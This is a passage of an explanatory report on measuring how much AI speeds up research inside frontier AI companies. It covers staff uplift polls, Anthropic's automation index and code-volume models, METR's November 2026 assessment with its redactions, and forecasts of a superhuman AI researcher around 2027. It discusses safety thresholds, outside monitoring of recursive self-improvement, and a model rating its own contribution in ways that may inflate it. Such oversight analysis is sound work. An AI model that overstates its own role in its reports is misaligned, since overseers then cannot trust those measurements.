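| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | mean about 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 130 | about 4 times |
| Autumn 2026 | number not published | about 12 times |

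The Opus 4.5 figures come from a thread by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk that the LessWrong user wunan reposted. Wijk suspected at the time that they were inflated. The last figure, the largest in the table, comes from Cotra's essay on the acceleration. It is the weakest entry because she describes it as informal.

The exact wording of the question matters a great deal, and the wording used in the March survey is not available. METR describes that survey as a poll on Slack, the workplace chat service. Respondents may think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have understood the questions this way, in which case their answers would measure speed and overstate the gain in value.

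### Can a fourfold gain be right?

Anthropic wrote in its report on Mythos Preview that it took the fourfold figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in April 2026 that a true gain of that size would have enormous consequences. He distinguished four things that "four times as productive" could mean:

- The company would accept losing all its AI if every employee instead worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. This is labour uplift.
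- It would accept losing all its AI in return for four times as many employees of the same quality. This is a smaller gain, because extra people get in each other's way.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if much of the work had little value.
- AI did three-quarters of the work, for example by writing three-quarters of the code. It is hard to turn this into any of the others.

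If Anthropic meant the first, Greenblatt said, he would expect AI that can fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years. But he didn't believe it. He guessed that the labour uplift was about 1.55, and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He calculated that an uplift of 1.55 makes AI progress about 18% faster, which agrees with the 15–20% Dario Amodei had given in February.

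Greenblatt also found a problem in Anthropic's reasoning about risk. The company watches for a doubling of overall progress, and wrote that this would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. Greenblatt thought that about 5 would be enough, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Either Anthropic had a very different model of research, which he asked it to publish, or the survey number didn't measure labour uplift at all. The second seems more likely, because the survey was a quick poll.

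METR had made a related complaint about a different question in the survey of 16 staff on Opus 4.6. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines how Anthropic used that survey to argue that the model could not automate AI research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

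The survey's wording also leaned toward low answers. Its introduction told staff that their answers were a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no.

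Anthropic largely cooperated with METR. It shared the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, in which METR saw no sign of strong pressure. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of outside evidence, such as METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research after months of public use.

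The two criticisms suggest that the survey of 16 may have understated the model's capability, while the productivity polls probably overstate its usefulness. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI's effect by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, a reported 4x productivity gain is actually about 2.7x, and a reported 12x gain is 8x. Nobody has measured whether that factor still holds, or whether it applies to people who use these tools all day.

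Evidence since April has made the fourfold figure easier to believe. In July Kwa inferred an uplift above 2 from the volume of code alone, and in November METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 5.3 if faster researchers are the only cause. If the autumn figure of 12 were the true uplift, the pace would have roughly tripled, so that figure still looks too high on his assumptions. It fits better with Cotra's assumptions, which give labour less influence on progress.

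### Why trials get harder as AI gets better

A trial could settle much of this, but the more people depend on AI, the harder it is to find out what they would do without it, partly because of the cost. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without, paying participants $150 an hour costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without. A real research project that takes one month with AI might take most of a year by hand, and few companies would let a good researcher spend a year that way.

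Measuring time has become harder too. Programmers used to work on one task until it was finished, but now they often start an agent and do something else while it works. Some of METR's participants said they couldn't tell how many hours to record for each task. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, such as the code itself or the amount of tests and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the times with and without it weren't fully comparable. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

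The measured speed-up also depends on which tasks are chosen. A list of tasks that made sense before AI leaves out work that people now attempt only because of it, while a list of today's tasks gives an absurdly large speed-up because it includes many that nobody would do by hand, such as the 30-fold website. METR (2026) faced this problem in a cheaper alternative to a trial, published in February. A language model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff working with Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. Compared with the time the staff spent, the estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes that the real gain in productivity was substantially lower.

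Paying people more or running shorter, more intensive trials would help with the refusals. Randomising people instead of tasks would stop participants from withholding particular tasks, but it would put off even more of those who can't imagine working without AI. METR also suggests asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. An employer could run that experiment more easily than an outside group and would have better reasons to want the answer.

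The most practical change so far has been to drop the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, much like the RE-Bench task. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks where AI helps most.

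People did this task 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, but the total speedup is unknown because there was no comparison with working without AI. Fable 5's total would be 2.7 times if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, and 4.5 times if Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as fast. The task also has a quick, automatic score, so the newer model's advantage could be smaller in work where someone first has to decide what is worth speeding up.

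## What company records show about automation

AI companies' records of code, agent sessions and finished tasks provide evidence about automation beyond trials and surveys. In September 2026 Anthropic used such records to build an *automation index*, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with measures of how well staff oversee agents and how the company divides its compute.

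### How the automation index works

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Claude then rated AI's role in each task on a six-level scale from the same list, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the measured work. By August it led 26%, and it was at least a collaborator in over 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

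An incident that Anthropic described in June illustrates how the levels differ. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. Claude probably led that task, since the engineer supplied little more than the goal. If the two had traded theories and shared the testing, it would look more like collaboration. Full autonomy would presumably mean that nobody had to point Claude at the problem.

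### Reading the 26%

Because "leading" is a level below full autonomy, a person still did some of the work in every one of those tasks. That work could have been a five-minute briefing or a day of checking, which would affect the speed of research very differently.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate the underlying change, because a task counts only if Claude leads it. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a small improvement would have made all of them count at once.

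The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100, each of which would take a person half an hour, and the other 74 would take four hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the work measured in human time. Neither figure measures how important the tasks are. Choosing the training method for the next flagship model is one task, and it may matter more than a hundred bug fixes.

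New tasks can raise the index even if AI takes over none of the old ones. If a team keeps doing its usual 100 tasks and also gives Claude 35 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude leads 26% of the 135. Anthropic has jobs like this. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. But a company could deal with this by rating the same mix of tasks every time, as statisticians do when they price a fixed basket of goods.

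The effect of having Claude judge its own work is easier to check. A model may count the researcher's ideas as its own, and written records leave out what people worked out in a meeting or on a walk. Both errors raise the index. They should distort the trend less than the level if the same model rated both months by the same rules. People could measure the bias by rating a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

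Even a perfect index wouldn't measure the labour uplift. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take by hand, and Claude saves 90% of that time on the 26% of work it leads and nothing on the 10% where it plays little part. If collaboration saves half the time on the remaining 64%, the uplift is about 2.2. If it saves only a fifth, the uplift is under 1.6. The uplift therefore depends heavily on how much time people save in ordinary collaboration, which the 26% figure doesn't cover.

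### Counting agents and their hours

If all of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents worked around the clock, they would log as many hours as 126,000 people with forty-hour weeks.

The company's record of hours suggests that its agents don't do the work of 126,000 full-time equivalents, or that much of their work happens in the background. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. At that ratio, 126,000 full-time equivalents would imply a staff of 21,000, about twice what Denain and colleagues had estimated for the leading AI companies combined in 2025.

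Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. The same employees' output rose over time as they adopted new AI tools, which rules out the explanation that Anthropic simply hired better staff. However, people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it.

Anthropic's hiring has changed in the same direction. A smaller share of its openings are for junior technical staff, and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. Hiring decisions have greater consequences than survey answers, so they are somewhat better evidence of what managers believe. But fast-growing companies may change whom they hire for other reasons too.

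### Who writes the code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. The higher figure in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covers all code, including scripts and experiments that are never merged. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes an earlier figure from *TIME* of 70–90% for the code used in developing future models.

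A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of very low-value code.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and says it doesn't reward people for lines of code.

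The 80% figure and the eightfold increase are not fully consistent. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024. That is hard to believe at a company where one employee reports having written no code for about five months. Either Claude's share of merged code is well above 80%, or other automated tools produced some of the rest.

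Anthropic is also an extreme case. Claude Code accounted for only 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

People at Anthropic still have to review what Claude writes, which limits how much Claude can speed up the work. The Next Web calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Review slows the work more when the code is longer or harder to follow. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now, though not everyone there agrees.

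The company has responded by having Claude check every proposed change before it joins the codebase. When Anthropic ran this check on old changes, Claude found about a third of the bugs that had passed earlier checks and caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Staff also do what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to track what their agents are doing, which uses up some of the time that agents save.

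### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out how much more research an eightfold increase in code represents. Suppose coding used to take up a share β of a researcher's time, and AI speeds up nothing else. The simplest model gives

labour uplift = (increase in code)^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This model assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and everything else that a researcher produces, but Kwa found that the choice of σ hardly affects the answer:

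| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

With a low σ, extra code is worth little without more thinking, so researchers who can code faster move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times the code in the few hours left, they must be coding extremely fast, and the time this frees makes up for the low value of the extra code. With a high σ, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because the eightfold increase is close to the roughly 7.4-fold increase at which they cancel best. The estimate would depend more on σ if the increase had been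 much larger or smaller.

Kwa thinks a σ below 0.5 is implausible, because it would mean Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than a sixth of their time coding. At σ = 0, code output could not have more than doubled. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

The value of β matters much more. Kwa chose a half because that was roughly the median of the values people he asked found reasonable. If coding took up only a third of researchers' time before AI, the same formula gives an uplift of exactly 2. If it took up a quarter, the uplift is 1.7.

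AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, with β still at 0.5, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. He sees three plausible ways it could be below 2.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten programmers with data for both conditions added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and 8 times that spring.

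Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a redo of a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He argues that even this code has some value, because the person could have spent the time on core work. If AI makes such a job 25 times as fast, one hour's work produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. That output should be worth at least an hour of core work, or 4% of what those 25 hours would normally be worth.

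That argument depends on people spending their time where it does the most good. Kwa's third worry is that they don't, perhaps because writing code with agents is more fun than the rest of the job.

Kwa concludes that only very large effects could bring the uplift below 2, and gives 2.5 as a central estimate. But going by his own numbers, smaller effects seem to be enough. In the simple model, the uplift drops below 2 if more than half of today's lines add nothing, and wordiness at the central estimate already accounts for 45% of them. But AI surely helps with other parts of research too, and if it makes them 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. The code record is therefore evidence of a substantial uplift, but not enough to tell whether the figure is nearer 2 or 3.

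The 5.8-fold increase in code in early 2026 gives an uplift of about 2.4 in the simple model. Under the formula Kwa uses to convert uplift into pace, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure sorts the tokens that coding agents produce into Epoch AI's six phases of research. This shows what kinds of work the agents do, but not their share of all the work, which Anthropic's index tries to measure. Every category grew between January and August.

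Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff worked. Anthropic's ratio of 6 to 1 isn't directly comparable, because it counts only interactive agents and includes employees outside research.

Each active experimenter at OpenAI also ran more experiments in August than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it had far more compute by then, which would allow more experiments with or without agents.

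OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved their questions to another channel run by people. This count is harder to explain away than measures that depend on an AI judge or on people's opinions of their own productivity. The drop suggests that agents are solving everyday problems that used to take up colleagues' time, but it doesn't measure how much sooner a better model arrives as a result.

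OpenAI also published rare data on how restricting a model affects the use of compute. On August 7 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers had quickly found other uses for most of the chips, so restricting one model may change what a company studies more than how much research it does.

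Google DeepMind's clearest disclosures are of individual gains, such as the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time, and they don't show how much of the company's research is automated. There is even less evidence on Chinese developers. Outsiders can test the agents these companies release, such as Moonshot's Kimi Code, but can't tell from those tests how much of a company's own research its agents do. In October 2026, Perrigo wrote in *TIME* about a report that he called a rare look at how companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI.

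OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor figures like the automation index.

In an early test of such access that autumn, Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them against that evidence. People who see the same records can also interpret them differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have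 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

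## METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR first measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then tried to work out how much of the change AI had caused. Code volume, agent hours and productivity surveys, by contrast, measure the work that goes into a model.

### Eleven weeks with the company's records

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied the company's figures for benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list of evidence from METR, including Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds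 up its work and its forecasts of how a future model would score.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so their scores are Anthropic's own measurements. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

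Mowshowitz writes that the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole period. Today's models get nearly everything right on many tests that were hard in early 2024, and a 2024 model would score close to zero on many of today's hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It treats each score as the result of a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

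expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program fits the abilities, difficulties and values of *a* together, using all the known scores.

Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a is 1 for both. The hard benchmark is then about 2.8 units more difficult. If a newer model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, it is about 1.4 units above the old model, and the formula predicts that it would score about 94% on the easy one.

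The example also shows why saturated benchmarks are a problem. Going from 94% to 98% on the easy test takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 76%, but a few faulty questions could hide the 4-point gain or create a false one. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, includes models the company has never released. It can also plot models by the date they became available to most employees, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful facts in the assessment. A model can help with research for months before its public release, or without ever being released, and a chart of public releases would miss that help.

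### From 1.1 to 2.9

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval is narrower than the full uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Under different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

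Those assumptions matter because benchmark scores show the order of the models much better than the distances between them. Suppose models gained 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together than the index assumes, those 20 points might be equal to only 11 of the earlier ones, and the pace would have risen by a factor of 1.1 instead of doubling. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't show whether the pace doubled or hardly changed.

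METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it can't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. How far the gains extend to open-ended work is unknown. Scripps News left out the qualifier about tasks in the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which describes the company as developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

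The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. The internal models rule that out, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If so, part of the past year's gain was a one-off, and a forecast that assumes the 1.9 rate will continue is too fast.

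When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor measure of Anthropic's progress. The 1.9 estimate would be too high under the first explanation but not under the second, and the published data don't show which is right.

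Time horizons, METR's other main measure, don't clearly show a break in the trend. They rose from four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about five hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.2 months. The newest doubling time, for public models from several developers, is 3.6 months. This comparison overstates the earlier pace, because part of that growth came between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder. Kinniment and colleagues, who produced METR's latest tests of public models, say in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

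### A speed-up that OpenAI had first

The choice of baseline is another problem. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like an acceleration.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, turned this into a specific rival explanation in November 2026. The best scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So Anthropic's might be the same event a year late, caused by large-scale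 reinforcement learning on reasoning.

Epoch AI's analysis makes the first half of this argument credible. On three of its four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

The second half is harder to establish. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if the company took most of another year to train such models at a scale that mattered. This is possible, and someone with access to Anthropic's training records could check it. METR had that access and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026, though it agrees that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. After interviewing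 the people involved, Anthropic attributed the jump with Mythos Preview to human research, but said it could not publish the details.

If both accounts are partly right, one cause started the acceleration and another has kept it going. The second taking over just as the first faded, with the slope staying about the same, would be something of a coincidence. But the chart has so few models that no one could tell if the slope had dipped and recovered.

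### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could look at the company's records, and a change large enough to explain a doubling would be hard to miss. For example, if training compute and better algorithms each used to triple effective compute every year, the combined gain was ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain each year. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, training compute would have to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold.

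With that excluded, METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.7. If so, Anthropic without AI would be moving only about 1.15 times as fast as it used to.

Anthropic removed the reasons for the 80%, among other things, as Cotra points out. Most of what remains public comes from the interviews, which Brinsa describes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

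The figure of 12 for staff's own speed-up comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers, since someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive. In the OpenAI survey that implied an uplift of only 1.3, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to have frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that a labour uplift of 1.3 speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true effect to be larger, though not by much.

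METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experiment compute, the subject of his other objection. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates how the credit divides if Anthropic added chips for experiments in proportion to its researchers' productivity. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress, and labour, with its exponent of 0.55, accounts for 55% of the gain. This split attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI's labour and the other 36 to the extra chips.

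Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also caused the increase in experiment compute. The distinction between faster researchers and extra compute matters more for forecasts. A company can keep adding AI researchers, but once most of its chips are running experiments, it can't double that number again without buying more. If Tadepalli is right, some of the acceleration came from a source that will run out sooner. However, he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures on how the company allocates its chips.

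Google DeepMind's progress is also hard to explain if AI assistance now decides which company leads. Its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's, according to Tadepalli, yet its newest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with both companies' public models. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models. METR studied only Anthropic, and no comparable study shows whether the other companies have sped up for the same reasons.

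For now, AI helps mostly by working with people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment without METR's agreement. METR could state that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. The redactions covered most of the key evidence, and Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

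A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe. According to Bot Mutiny, this includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress might have answered several of the objections above, because if compute multipliers began arriving faster, that would be an acceleration regardless of how the benchmarks are spaced.

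The argument therefore depends heavily on METR's reputation. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the dispute. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

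Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is reasonable if the acceleration is real and dangerous, but keeping the details secret also benefits Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get the report at all, and wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

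Anthropic also dropped part of the study before METR had reached a conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

The redactions affect METR's finding on bottlenecks too. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had information that economists debating elasticities lack, including Anthropic's own forecasts. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR considered or how close any of them was. The finding also covers only one year, and most sceptics expect compute to become a hard limit when AI labour has grown a hundredfold or more, which could take longer.

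### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report alongside the assessment. In the review, METR suggested that the company's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about a phrase in the public version of the report, where Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and Brinsa compares the two. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than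 "less than two".

The public statement accurately described the central estimate. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and nobody can measure the pace well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would not have guessed that the company was so close to the threshold or so unsure which side it was on.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the problems with the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. METR estimates that this then happened.

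Brinsa is more concerned about the delay. The reviewed models dated from mid-July, but the public didn't learn how close the estimate was until 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice the old pace, that is as much progress as used to take more than seven months.

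## Forecasts of when AI will replace human AI researchers

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues all agreed that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Less than three months before, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

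They wrote the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. But the update gives a date for each of six methods, which shows how much the forecast depends on the method.

### Six ways to get a date

Forecasters pick a quantity that rises as AI gets better at research, guess what level would be enough to replace human AI researchers, and extend the trend until it reaches that level.

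One simple method extrapolates from AI's current research taste. It estimates how that taste compares with human researchers' now, then assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration. The forecast depends heavily on that rate. If AI needs another 25 points on a capability index to choose experiments as well as the best people, getting there would take about 10 months at Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year, or 20 months at the earlier rate of 15.

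Another method extrapolates the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used a version of this method for coding. It subtracted 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, and estimated how fast the remainder doubles. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 2 in November 2025 and about 12 in autumn 2026, so the remainder grew from 1 to 11, doubling roughly every three months. If the true autumn figure was 3, the remainder doubled only once in that time, and at that rate each further doubling would take more than three times as long.

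The method based on Anthropic's automation index extrapolates the share of research tasks at each level of automation. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If that share kept growing at the same rate, Claude would lead all of the work by early 2028, or sooner if growth sped up. However, Claude did none of the work fully autonomously in either month, so there is no trend yet to extrapolate for full autonomy, the level that matters most.

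The most elaborate method simulates how better AI speeds up research and how faster research improves AI. Nobody knows the right settings, so the AI Futures Project runs the simulation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. For the November update, the group kept only the runs in which AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the figure it inferred from METR's assessment. It then looked at when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in those runs.

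| Method | What it uses | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered simulation | AI-driven pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | how much more each extra index point now speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | strength of the loop of AI improving AI | sometime in 2027 |
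| Automation levels | Anthropic's records of who does which tasks | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

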